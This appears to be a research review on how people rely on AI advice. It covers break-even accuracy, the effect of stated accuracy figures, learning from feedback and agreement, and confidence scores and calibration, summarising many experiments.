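Suppose people are right 65 percent of the time alone, a model is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In every 100 cases, only the model is right in 28 and only the person is right in 13. Suppose also that people are told different accuracy figures for this same model, and that they switch to its advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 4.5 percentage points if a low figure leads them to switch in 30 percent of disagreements, and by 7.5 points if a high figure leads them to switch in 50 percent.

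The higher figure seems to have improved their decisions by 3 points. If the model had been right on only half of the cases, the same rise in switching would have made their decisions 3 points worse. Neither experiment would show the accuracy at which the gain turns into a loss, because the accuracy of the predictions stayed constant.

Such an experiment can still help calculate a break-even accuracy if it reports separately, for each stated accuracy, how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice. Those two rates determine the ratio in the break-even formula. Yin and colleagues report only the pooled switch rate, so their results show that stating a high accuracy makes people follow the model more, but not whether it makes them less selective.

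### A stated accuracy of 75 percent

He and colleagues tested a single accuracy figure in the middle of the range. Their 281 participants decided whether to accept or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's prediction. One group saw only the prediction, a second also read that the system was 75 percent accurate, and a third read the figure with an analogy. Each participant in the third group read that the system was about as reliable as either a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

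Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly affected the agreement rate or the switch rate. Aided accuracy was 48 percent with an analogy, significantly lower than the 54 percent without the figure and the 55 percent with it.

The null result for the plain figure of 75 percent is consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where Yin and colleagues also found no effect at similar levels. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. He and colleagues chose a sample size that would reliably detect an effect explaining about 6 percent of the variance. In the speed-dating experiment, varying the stated accuracy from no figure to 95 percent explained only about that much of the variance in switch rates.

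Participants would have done well to follow the advice, since the system was right on seven of the ten applications, while twenty people who worked without advice in a pilot study were right on only 43 percent. He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own skill at judging loans. This would fit the speed-dating results, in which people followed the model more once they had seen both scores. But it is still a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants how many applications they thought they could judge correctly.

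The drop in accuracy with analogies is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that comparisons with weather and vaccines reminded people that the system could fail, which made them rely on it less. However, neither measure of reliance fell significantly, nor did reported trust. Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well felt they understood the system better, but their decisions were no better. In a follow-up study, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn, and their behaviour did not differ significantly from one analogy to another. That study had no group without an analogy, so it could not confirm that analogies lower accuracy.

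### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

A figure can also serve as a warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, asked 175 university students to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the students had learned which colour had to be in the majority for a positive diagnosis. They saw 60 samples, each with a recommendation from a simulated AI.

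The AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples (83.3 percent). All ten mistakes were on samples with 40 percent dark and 60 percent light cells. Before the task, one group read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong.

| What students read | Their errors on samples with wrong advice | Their average estimate of the AI's error rate |
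|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 27.3% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 35.0% |
| Nothing | 29% | 22.3% |

The evidence that the wording matters is weak, although the error rates fall in the order one would expect if mentioning mistakes made people more careful. The two wordings never differed significantly from each other. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group told nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the ten wrongly advised samples. Vicente and Matute describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song that compared the same two figures with no information in a different task. Both wordings made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, and again the wordings did not differ.

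The students' estimates of the error rate are also puzzling. Those who had read nothing about accuracy came closest to the true rate of 16.7 percent, and those who had read "80% correct" were furthest away. Answers in this last group also varied much more than in the others. Some of these students may have mistakenly given the share of correct recommendations, which would raise the group's average, but we can't tell from the published averages.

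Greater caution helped here because the task was so easy. When students later worked without the AI, they misjudged only 3 to 5 percent of the mirror-image samples, those with 60 percent dark cells, so a system that was right 83.3 percent of the time could do little to help them. In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, students who had read a general warning about AI errors still made more errors with the AI than students who worked without it. With the loan applications, where the system was much more accurate than the people, the same caution would have lowered their accuracy. Whether a change in how often people follow advice helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the model is above or below the break-even accuracy.

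### 97 percent against 67 percent

In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a very large difference in stated accuracy would produce a large difference in trust. All 1,072 online participants read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had reduced violent crime in Kentucky, and then a correction from an automated fact-checker. They learned the system's stated accuracy, either 67 or 97 percent, only after reading the correction. Both figures were fictitious.

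On a seven-point scale, people rated the system's reliability at 4.53 on average if they had read that it was 67 percent accurate, and 4.99 if they had read 97 percent. The difference was statistically significant but only about a third of a standard deviation. After a first pilot, the researchers tried to strengthen the contrast by calling the better system "industry-leading" and the worse one a "prototype", but these labels did not significantly change the ratings.

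Amaddio and colleagues concede that 97 percent was unrealistically high for such a system, and one possible reason is that some participants may have dismissed it. Another is that people had already seen the verdict when they read the figure. Supporters of gun control, whose side the correction contradicted, rated the system as less reliable, especially when they had read that it was 67 percent accurate. The ratings therefore partly reflected whether people liked the verdict.

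The figure did affect people's beliefs somewhat. The 97 percent group endorsed the false claim about half a point less on a seven-point scale, and their endorsement depended less on their political views. The study did not measure how accurate participants thought the system was, so we cannot tell whether they believed the figure but gave it little weight, or never believed it.

### Checking whether the manipulation worked

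When a study finds no effect of stating the model's accuracy, the result is hard to interpret unless the researchers know whether participants noticed and remembered the figure. Vicente and Matute showed it once, before 60 cases, while He and colleagues repeated it with every prediction. The simplest check is to ask participants at the end which figure they read.

People who remember the figure may still not believe it. Researchers can check by asking participants how many of the next 100 cases they expect the model to get right. The question should come before the first prediction, so that the answer does not depend on how the model performs or whether people like its predictions. Asking may draw attention to the figure, so it is safer to ask only a random part of the sample and see whether those people behave differently. Asking participants to estimate their own accuracy in the same way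 would test the explanation that He and colleagues propose: people can believe a figure of 75 percent and still ignore the advice if they think they are right 85 percent of the time.

People can also treat any accuracy figure as an endorsement, as Lai and Tan's workers did even with a figure of 50 percent. Suresh and colleagues found something similar with true figures. Their 175 participants told similar animals apart or judged which of two crowds was larger. They could watch short videos about the model, including one about its accuracy on that kind of image. Participants who had watched the accuracy video agreed with the model more often, even with many of its wrong recommendations. But the stated accuracy, which ranged from 72 to 93 percent, was not correlated with how much they trusted the model. Some participants had chosen to watch the video, so those who watched may have differed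 from those who didn't.

To test whether people follow a model more simply because they are told an accuracy figure, an experiment needs a group told no figure and a group told a figure no better than chance. If the second group follows the model more than the first, being told a figure has this effect. Comparing only groups told 70 and 90 percent would miss it, because both groups are told a figure.

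Participants who are told no accuracy figure still have their own expectations, so they are not a neutral comparison group. In another study by Amaddio and colleagues, 302 participants who had read no figure expected the fact-checker to be about 70 percent accurate on average, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. If people expect similar accuracy from other models, this would help explain why telling them a figure between 60 and 75 percent so often has no effect. These expectations date from 2023 and may have changed since, so a new study should measure its own participants' expectations.

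Finally, the stated accuracy may not match the model's accuracy on the cases in the study. A model that is right 75 percent of the time overall will get between six and nine of ten random cases right in about 87 percent of samples. Deliberate selection can produce larger gaps, as in the speed-dating study, where people who read "95%" saw a model that was right 80 percent of the time. Researchers should calculate the model's accuracy on the exact cases they use and report it beside the stated figure. They should also ask participants at the end how often they think the model was right. If the answers are closer to the model's accuracy on those cases than to the stated figure, participants have been judging the model by its predictions, and the groups may no longer differ in what they believe about it.

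## Letting people learn accuracy from feedback or from agreement

People need something to compare a model's predictions with in order to judge them. An experimenter can show the true answer after every case, show only a summary score (as Yin and colleagues did halfway through their speed-dating task), or show neither. Participants who get no feedback can still notice how often the model's predictions match their own.

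### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Let h be unaided accuracy and a model accuracy, as before. On a yes-or-no task, the person and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected share of agreement before the person sees any prediction is

ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

| Model accuracy | Agreement if the person is right 90% of the time | If right 65% of the time | If right 50% of the time |
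|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 59% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 65% | 50% |

Each extra percentage point of model accuracy raises agreement by 2h − 1 points, where h is the person's own accuracy. The increase is 0.8 points for someone who is right 90 percent of the time, 0.3 for someone who is right 65 percent of the time, and zero for someone who guesses. Someone who guesses agrees with a perfect model as often as with a random one, so she can't use agreement to tell them apart.

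Even people who do better than chance learn a model's accuracy slowly from agreement. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model is 60 or 80 percent accurate, and accepts a one in ten chance of being mistaken either way. She needs about 33 cases if she sees the true answers. If she can only count how often the model agrees with her, she needs about 56 cases when her own answers are right 90 percent of the time, and about 450 when they are right 65 percent of the time. Most of the experiments described so far gave each participant 60 cases or fewer.

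Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that people who take the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will rate a good adviser too low unless they are always right themselves. Someone who knows her own accuracy can correct for this:

a = (agreement − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1).

A person who knows that her unaided accuracy is 65 percent, and who agrees with the model 59 percent of the time, can correctly infer that the model is 80 percent accurate. But if she believes her own accuracy is 90 percent, she will infer from the same rate of agreement that the model is only 61 percent accurate. Overconfident people therefore undervalue a model that disagrees with them.

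Shared errors distort the estimate in the other direction. If b is the share of cases that both get right, agreement is 1 − h − a + 2b, so it rises when both are right on more of the same cases, even if neither becomes more accurate. In the Broward County data, COMPAS and the majority vote of 20 workers agreed on 67.9 percent of defendants, compared with the 54.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. With that 67.9 percent and the crowd's accuracy of 64.9 percent, the correction formula estimates COMPAS's accuracy at 110 percent, when it was actually 65.2 percent.

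Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people weight each agreement or disagreement by how sure they were of their own answer, rather than simply counting them. They call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. The reasoning is that if you are certain of your answer, anyone who disagrees must be wrong, but you learn little from a disagreement when you are guessing.

Counting agreement only on the cases they feel sure about can greatly reduce the number of cases people need to judge a model's accuracy. Someone who guesses on half the cases and is right on 80 percent of the others is right 65 percent of the time overall. On the cases she feels sure about, she agrees with a model that is 60 percent accurate 56 percent of the time and with one that is 80 percent accurate 68 percent of the time. This gap is twice as large as the gap across all cases, so she needs about 210 cases instead of about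 450 to tell the two models apart, even though she uses only half of them. However, she learns only how the model does on cases she finds easy, and she has to assume that it does equally well on the rest.

### Whether people use agreement

In their first experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 participants judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 percent of the time. After each first answer, the participant heard an opinion from one of four virtual advisers, each shown as a photograph with a voice. Two advisers were right on 80 percent of trials and two on 60 percent, and each appeared a hundred times. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual trials.

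According to the formula, the better advisers would have agreed with participants on about 62 percent of trials and the worse ones on about 54 percent. Participants rated the better advisers as more competent, and this difference did not depend significantly on whether they got feedback. But when the researchers tested each group separately, the difference was significant only with feedback (p = 0.008, compared with 0.07 without it). With 23 people in each group, these results are some evidence that people can learn without feedback, but not that they learn equally well. In later experiments, the researchers broke the link between agreement and accuracy by making the advice depend on participants' first answers. Participants then misplaced their trust in the ways the heuristic predicts.

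Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested the idea with a model in place of the advisers. In their first experiment, 301 participants made two-step predictions about 30 speed dates and never learned whether any answer was right. The first twenty were dates for which people in a pilot study had felt sure of their answers and mostly agreed. On these, the model matched the majority's answer 40, 70 or 100 percent of the time, depending on the group, but it was right 70 percent of the time in every group. For the last ten dates, which people felt unsure about, every group saw the same model's predictions.

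Participants followed the model more on those last ten dates if it had agreed with them more on the first twenty. The average switch rates of the lowest-agreement and highest-agreement groups differed by about half a standard deviation. Participants who had seen more agreement also believed the model was more accurate, although it wasn't, and followed both its right and wrong predictions more.

The design covers the full range of possible agreement with the majority. The majority, like each model, was right on 14 of the first 20 dates, so a model could agree with it on as few as 8 or as many as 20. The model that agreed least was right on all six dates that the majority got wrong, while the model that agreed most made exactly the majority's mistakes and could correct none of them. People who use agreement to choose which model to follow can therefore end up preferring the one least able to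 help them.

Lu and Yin's third experiment, also without feedback, varied how sure people felt about the cases on which they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing on cases they felt sure about made people follow the model less, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases on which they agreed. This result is less secure than the first because the researchers excluded the 94 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model most. They did this because the groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, but excluding people after the manipulation can itself create differences between groups.

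Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, looked for the same effect on cases people found hard and mostly did not find it. Their 493 participants predicted whether Pennsylvania offenders would be rearrested. The team trained two models that were each right 66 percent of the time on test data. On ten hard cases where the two models gave opposite answers, the software chose which prediction to show so that the "AI" agreed with each participant once, five times or nine times. This let the team control agreement for each person using only real predictions. In the next fifteen cases, participants who had seen more agreement followed the model about as often as those who had seen less.

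The agreement formula may explain this. Participants were right on only 45 percent of the hard cases, so agreement on those cases carried almost no information, and they felt less sure about them than about the easy ones. Agreement did make participants who received no feedback more confident in their own predictions, without good reason, since they were no better than chance on those cases.

### What a summary score changes

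In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 new participants saw the model's score after the first twenty dates. The score was either 50 or 80 percent, and the model had agreed with the majority on either 50 or 80 percent of those dates. On the last ten dates, people followed the model more if its score was 80 percent. How often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect.

Among people who saw a score of 80 percent, those who had disagreed with the model more often seemed to follow it slightly more, though the difference was not significant. Lu and Yin suggest that these people inferred that they had done badly themselves. Once people know the model's score, how often they agree with it is evidence about their own accuracy instead of the model's. Someone who agrees with an 80 percent accurate model on half the cases must be right on between 30 and 70 percent of them, and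 so is less accurate than the model. Someone who agrees with it on 80 percent of cases could be right on 60 to 100 percent of them.

### The true answer after every case

Feedback on every case can make people follow a model more or less. In the rearrest experiment, half the participants saw the true outcome after each of the first fifteen cases. Those who had disagreed with the model most later agreed with it 66 percent of the time if they had received feedback and 76 percent if they had not. Agreeing less was a reasonable reaction to the feedback. The two models gave opposite answers on every hard case, so exactly one was right each time, and the model participants saw was right about half the time.

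Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found the opposite in two experiments with 1,511 people, who estimated the chance that a couple would want a second date. Seeing the outcome after each case made participants move their estimates further towards the AI's. The researchers had chosen a task on which the AI was better than people, so feedback mostly gave participants reasons to trust it. Yet participants' accuracy improved only slightly. Feedback also led them to overshoot the AI's estimate in some cases and to move away from it in others.

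Neither study used a model that was always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with advisers that were always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They got about half the answers right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text chats of up to five minutes, and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not that answer was true.

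The first four chats gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many participants adopted its answer. This is a switch rate with one disagreement per person:

| Experiment | True answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
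| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students), chats only | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, chats only | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (263 online decision-makers), GPT-5 only | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, none of the differences between good and bad records were significant, including the gap between 38 and 48 percent. The third experiment is the best evidence for the effect of feedback because it assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two took place at different times.

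The rates in the first two experiments are higher because the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. Feedback protected people from the adviser with a bad record, but it made them more likely to accept the first mistake of the adviser with a good record. Of those who received feedback, 67 percent accepted that mistake, compared with 38 percent of those who received none. An adviser that has been right four times in a row may well deserve trust, but this experiment could measure only the harm from trusting it, because its advice on the fifth question was always wrong.

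The experiments without feedback also removed agreement as a cue to accuracy. Every adviser, whether always right or always wrong, agreed with the participant in two of the first four chats and disagreed in the other two. Participants could judge the adviser only by the quality of its arguments, so these experiments don't show that people are unable to learn from agreement. Jones and colleagues say that this design may explain why their result differs from Pescetelli and Yeung's.

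They did so to some extent. In the first four chats of the third experiment, participants without feedback switched to the adviser's answer in 81 percent of disagreements when it was true and 48 percent when it was false. But those who had resisted false answers were no more suspicious of the adviser in the fifth chat. In the second experiment, people reported that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer errors than the other two, yet they followed all three equally. Ratings also didn't match behaviour in the first experiment, where participants gave the adviser that was never right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61 percent of them had taken its advice.

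Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer. With feedback, 25 percent followed the adviser if its record was perfect and 6 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. People thus learned from feedback in much the same way without a conversation, but the conversation made them much more likely to switch. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who also had to argue for assigned answers. A perfect record helped GPT-5 but made no significant difference for the humans. People took 51 percent of the humans' advice after a perfect record and 45 percent after a mixed one. Some human advisers supported true answers with invented facts, which may have kept them from getting credit for being right.

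Jones and colleagues also compared how often people switched to true and to false answers, using chats in which the truth of the answer did not depend on the adviser's record. People who had put their confidence at 50 out of 100 switched to 82 percent of false answers and 83 percent of true ones. At a confidence of 90, they switched to 60 percent of false answers and 77 percent of true ones. The ratio s_w / s_c is therefore close to 1 for unsure people, and their break-even accuracy is almost equal to their own accuracy. Feedback may lower both rates for a poor adviser without changing the ratio much, which would limit the damage but leave the break-even accuracy about the same.

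These were short chats in a single session, with no payment for correct answers, and few real systems are wrong every time. A language model's accuracy is also harder to set than a classifier's. The language models abandoned their assigned answer in 8 percent of the chats in which it was false, and in 54 percent of such chats for a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Researchers who assign wrong answers to a language model therefore need to read the transcripts, or have another model check them, to know what advice participants received.

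### Early errors

People seem to start with high trust in AI advice and lose it when they see mistakes. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 83 percent of people accepted GPT-5's answer in their first disagreement, and four correct answers did not significantly raise that rate. But the comparison was unfair because, in the group with the perfect record, the first answer was always true, while the last was false half the time. When the researchers used a fairer baseline, the rate rose from 74 to 90 percent, so people may gain some trust from a good record.

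A system's failures may also affect trust more than its successes do, as Yu and colleagues found in an experiment that Ahn and colleagues cite. In Ahn and colleagues' own data, people trusted the AI less on later cases after they had followed it and then found that their first estimate was better. They also often moved their later estimates away from its advice.

If people judge a model largely by its first few cases, chance in those cases can make models harder to compare. A model that is 80 percent accurate makes at least two mistakes in its first five cases 26 percent of the time, and one that is 60 percent accurate makes at most one mistake 34 percent of the time. So many participants will get a better first impression of the worse model. If everyone sees the cases in the same order, the researcher can't separate the effect of the model's accuracy from that of where its mistakes fell.

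Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, drew ten sequences of 30 cases and randomly assigned each participant to one, which makes it possible to check whether the results depend on the sequence. Participants saw the true answer after every case and then rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. Doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. A run of early mistakes could therefore lower both s_c and s_w in later cases. But the experiment did not randomize trust, and doctors who knew less may have both trusted the AI more and accepted more of its mistakes.

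A change in trust over a session doesn't prove that people are learning the model's accuracy. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had participants review and correct a system's output. The system's accuracy was constant in both tasks, but participants who checked its detection of objects in photographs thought it got worse over time, while those who checked its classification of texts thought it got better. To attribute a trend to the model's record, researchers need a second group whose model has a different record.

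### Choosing how much feedback to give

Feedback on every case gives people the best chance to learn how accurate the model is, and perhaps which kinds of case it gets wrong. But people also learn the task itself from feedback, as they did when predicting violent crime in Lin and colleagues' study, so a model that helps them at the start may no longer help by the end.

Ahn and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having participants make all their predictions alone before seeing any AI advice or outcomes. Participants then went through the same cases again with the AI. Feedback came only in the second round, so it could not affect the first answers, which measured unaided accuracy. It could still improve the final answers by teaching people about dating instead of about the AI. To separate these effects, a study also needs a group that revises its answers with feedback but without the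 AI.

Another option is to give feedback only in a first block and measure reliance in a second, as Fogliato and colleagues did. Switch rates in the second block then reflect what people have already learned, rather than an average over a period when the rates were still changing. If the feedback is a summary score between the blocks, people learn the model's accuracy but not the answer to any case, so they learn little about the task and can't learn which of the model's predictions to reject.

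Without feedback, people's skill at the task should change less, and a stated accuracy keeps more of its influence. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, told participants that the advice they received was 80 percent accurate and gave no feedback on individual questions. In one task, participants judged whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. Working alone, they were right 70.5 percent of the time, and advice labeled as coming from AI raised this by 3.5 percentage points. The advice was only about 73 percent accurate on this task, but participants had no correct answers to check it against.

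The drawback of withholding feedback is that an experiment may find no difference in reliance between a good and a bad model, particularly if people's own accuracy is near chance, because then they can't judge the model by how often it agrees with them. That can be a realistic result. If people can't tell which model they have, their switch rates stay roughly constant as its accuracy changes, as the break-even formula requires. The formula should therefore predict aided accuracy better in experiments without feedback than in those with it.

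In real use, people often get only partial feedback, as judges do when they detain defendants. In Lu and Yin's example of college admissions, staff can discover that a model recommended a student who then failed, but not that it advised against one who would have succeeded. An experiment that reveals the true answer whatever the participant decides shows participants both kinds of mistake, so it may overstate how well the college's staff could learn to judge the same model.

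## Showing the model's confidence in each case

An accuracy figure summarizes a model's whole record, so it doesn't help people decide which predictions to reject. Many models can also give each prediction a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the prediction is correct. If the scores were accurate, people could follow the model when it is probably right and rely on their own judgment otherwise. They would then switch to wrong predictions less often relative to right ones, which would lower the break-even accuracy.

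### Two models that are right 75 percent of the time

Suppose two models make yes-or-no predictions on the same ten cases, with these confidence scores:

| | Cases 1 to 5 | Cases 6 to 10 | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% each | 75% each | 7.5 |
| Model B | 100% each | 50% each | 7.5 |

Suppose too that all the scores are accurate. Model A's scores give no information beyond its overall accuracy. Model B is always right on the first five cases and no better than a coin toss on the others, and its scores distinguish the two groups.

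A person who is right 65 percent of the time on both kinds of case does best with model A by always following it, which makes her right 75 percent of the time. With model B, she can follow the five certain predictions and answer the other five cases herself, for an accuracy of (5 + 5 × 0.65) / 10 = 82.5 percent. She never switches to a wrong prediction, so s_w is zero and the advice can't lower her accuracy.

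This advantage disappears if she and the model are less accurate on the same cases. If she is right on 80 percent of the first five cases and 50 percent of the others, her unaided accuracy is still 65 percent. But if she uses model B in the same way, she is now right only 75 percent of the time, the same as if she followed it blindly. Confidence scores can improve on blind following only if they identify cases on which the person is more accurate than the model.

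### Testing the scores

Confidence scores are calibrated if about 80 percent of the predictions with a score of 80 percent are right, and likewise for other scores. To test this, a researcher can take cases the model did not see in training, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 predictions a score of 90 percent and gets 80 of them right, and gives another 100 a score of 60 percent and gets 60 right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 5 points.

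Checking the model's calibration requires many cases. In a bin of eight predictions that each have a 75 percent chance of being right, the share that are right has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 100 predictions, it is about 4 points. The forty cases in a typical experiment are therefore too few, and the researcher should use the full test set.

Model A passes this test perfectly, but its scores are useless for finding its mistakes. The AUC, used here to measure how often a right prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one, with ties counting half, is 0.83 for model B but 0.5 for model A, which is no better than chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most published AUCs for language models on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. It estimates that a model with a 25 percent error rate would have to withhold more than half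 of its correct answers to bring that rate down to 5 percent.

### Predicting who earns over $50,000

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use a model's confidence scores. Their 72 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and showed how many out of ten people with each attribute earned over $50,000. The researchers included these numbers and 20 practice cases with feedback to bring participants closer to the model's level.

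Participants then judged 40 cases. For each one, they first answered alone, then saw the model's information and chose between their own answer and the model's. If the two answers matched, the software recorded that answer as final, so participants could not abandon it, as the break-even formula assumes. They gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one, and they saw the correct answer after every case.

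The experiment had eight groups of nine people. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Half saw the model's prediction, and the others had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. The researchers also told half the participants, truthfully, that their model did not use marital status, so that these people had information the model lacked.

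Showing confidence scores made people rely on the model more when it was more confident. Without the scores, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Showing the scores made them switch much more often when the model's confidence was above 80 percent, but had little effect when it was lower. The pattern was the same for people who could not see the prediction. But the scores did not significantly change participants' accuracy with the model's help. Participants working alone were right 65 percent of the time and the model was right 75 percent of the time, and the researchers found no group whose final answers were clearly more accurate than the model's.

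### Shared difficulty or too few people

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't help because the same cases were hard for both people and the model, a form of error overlap. People usually already agreed with the model when its confidence was high, so they had few mistakes to correct. When its confidence was low, their answers were no better than the model's.

The other possible reason is the size of the experiment. Across all conditions, 36 people saw confidence scores and 36 did not, which gives 1,440 decisions in each group. Even if all these decisions were independent, the study could reliably detect only differences in aided accuracy of about 4.6 percentage points or more.

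The true effect was probably smaller than that. Suppose the scores raised switching by 30 points when the model's confidence was above 80 percent, and the model was 12 points more accurate than people in those cases. If people switched regardless of who was right, their accuracy in those cases would rise by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 points. These cases made up 40 percent of the experiment, so overall accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points. Detecting that gain would take roughly 16,000 decisions per group.

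So the lack of a significant effect on accuracy is weak evidence that people and the model found the same cases difficult. The accuracies at each confidence level are better evidence. Participants gave 576 unaided answers at each level, enough to estimate their accuracy to within about four points, and on average they were less accurate than the model at all five levels. There was therefore no confidence level at which people would clearly have done better to ignore the model, though they could have gained up to ten points by following it more.

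The group that knew marital status when the model did not was meant to create such cases. It did not, probably because the other attributes made up for the missing one. The model was right on 83 percent of test cases without marital status and 84 percent with it. A better test would give people information that the model can't reconstruct, and check in a pilot study that people outperform the model on some of the cases where it is uncertain.

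In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction, instead of a confidence score. The researchers compared them with the corresponding groups of nine from the first experiment. The charts had no significant effect on how often people switched or how accurate they were, and people did not switch more often when the model was more confident. Participants could have worked out the model's confidence by adding up the bars for and against, but the researchers doubt that people without training would think of this. With only nine people per group, the researchers could have missed an effect on accuracy of up to about nine points, so the result is weak evidence about explanations in general. Later experiments tested explanations with far larger samples.

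### How the choice of cases changes the model's accuracy

The full model was right on 84 percent of ordinary test data but only 75 percent of the cases in the experiment. The difference comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They divided the range of confidence from 50 to 100 percent into five equal bins and drew eight cases from each for every participant. If the scores are calibrated, the expected accuracy on such a sample is about

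(55 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 75 percent.

Any calibrated yes-or-no model would score about 75 percent on cases chosen this way, whether it was right on 70 or 90 percent of ordinary cases. The score results from the sampling, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about how good the model is.

Sampling evenly from the five confidence bins provides enough uncertain cases to study, but the results don't represent ordinary cases. Ordinary cases might, for example, fall into the bins in shares of 8, 10, 12, 24 and 46 percent, which would give the model an accuracy of 84 percent. Only 18 percent of them would have a confidence below 70 percent, compared with 40 percent of the cases in the experiment. People were also less accurate on the uncertain cases, so their unaided accuracy of 65 percent is probably lower than it would be on ordinary cases. Comparing that figure with the model's 84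 percent would greatly overstate the model's advantage.

Experimenters can correct for this by measuring unaided and aided accuracy separately at each confidence level, then averaging each across the levels, weighting each level by its share of ordinary cases. This works as long as people would treat a case the same way in both settings. They might not if they get feedback after every case, since they would learn that the model is right three times in four instead of five times in six.

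### When people see accuracy figures as well

The income experiment showed people confidence scores without a prominent accuracy figure, but Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed both in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. Their 1,224 participants did the speed-dating task. The stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent, and the model was right on 55 or 95 percent of the first twenty dates. The confidence scores were either all between 50 and 80 percent or all between 80 and 100 percent. As in the third experiment of Yin and colleagues, participants learned halfway through how accurate the model had been, and every group then saw the same yes-or-no predictions.

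After each date, participants also estimated the probability that the model's prediction was right. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the higher level of each factor raised this estimate and the switch rate. The figures for the first twenty dates come from the groups whose model was right on 55 percent of those dates.

| | Belief that the prediction is right | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
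| First twenty dates: confidence | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| First twenty dates: stated accuracy | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Last twenty dates: confidence | 0.56 | no clear effect |
| Last twenty dates: stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Last twenty dates: observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Once people had seen the model's score, its observed accuracy clearly determined how much they relied on it. Rechkemmer and Yin conclude that stated accuracy mattered most before that. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effects of 0.17 and 0.15 are almost the same size, although only the effect of stated accuracy was statistically reliable. In the groups whose model was right on 95 percent of the first dates, confidence had no detectable effect on switching.

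Confidence had its largest effect on belief, perhaps because people used the score as an anchor. Participants reported their belief as a number between 0 and 1, the same scale as the model's confidence score they had just read. The researchers also suggest that people see accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate.

These results don't contradict the income experiment, because the two studies varied confidence differently. In the income experiment, each participant saw scores from 50 to 100 percent and could compare cases. In the speed-dating experiment, each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, so the experiment tested whether people rely more on a generally confident model, not whether they use differences in confidence between cases.

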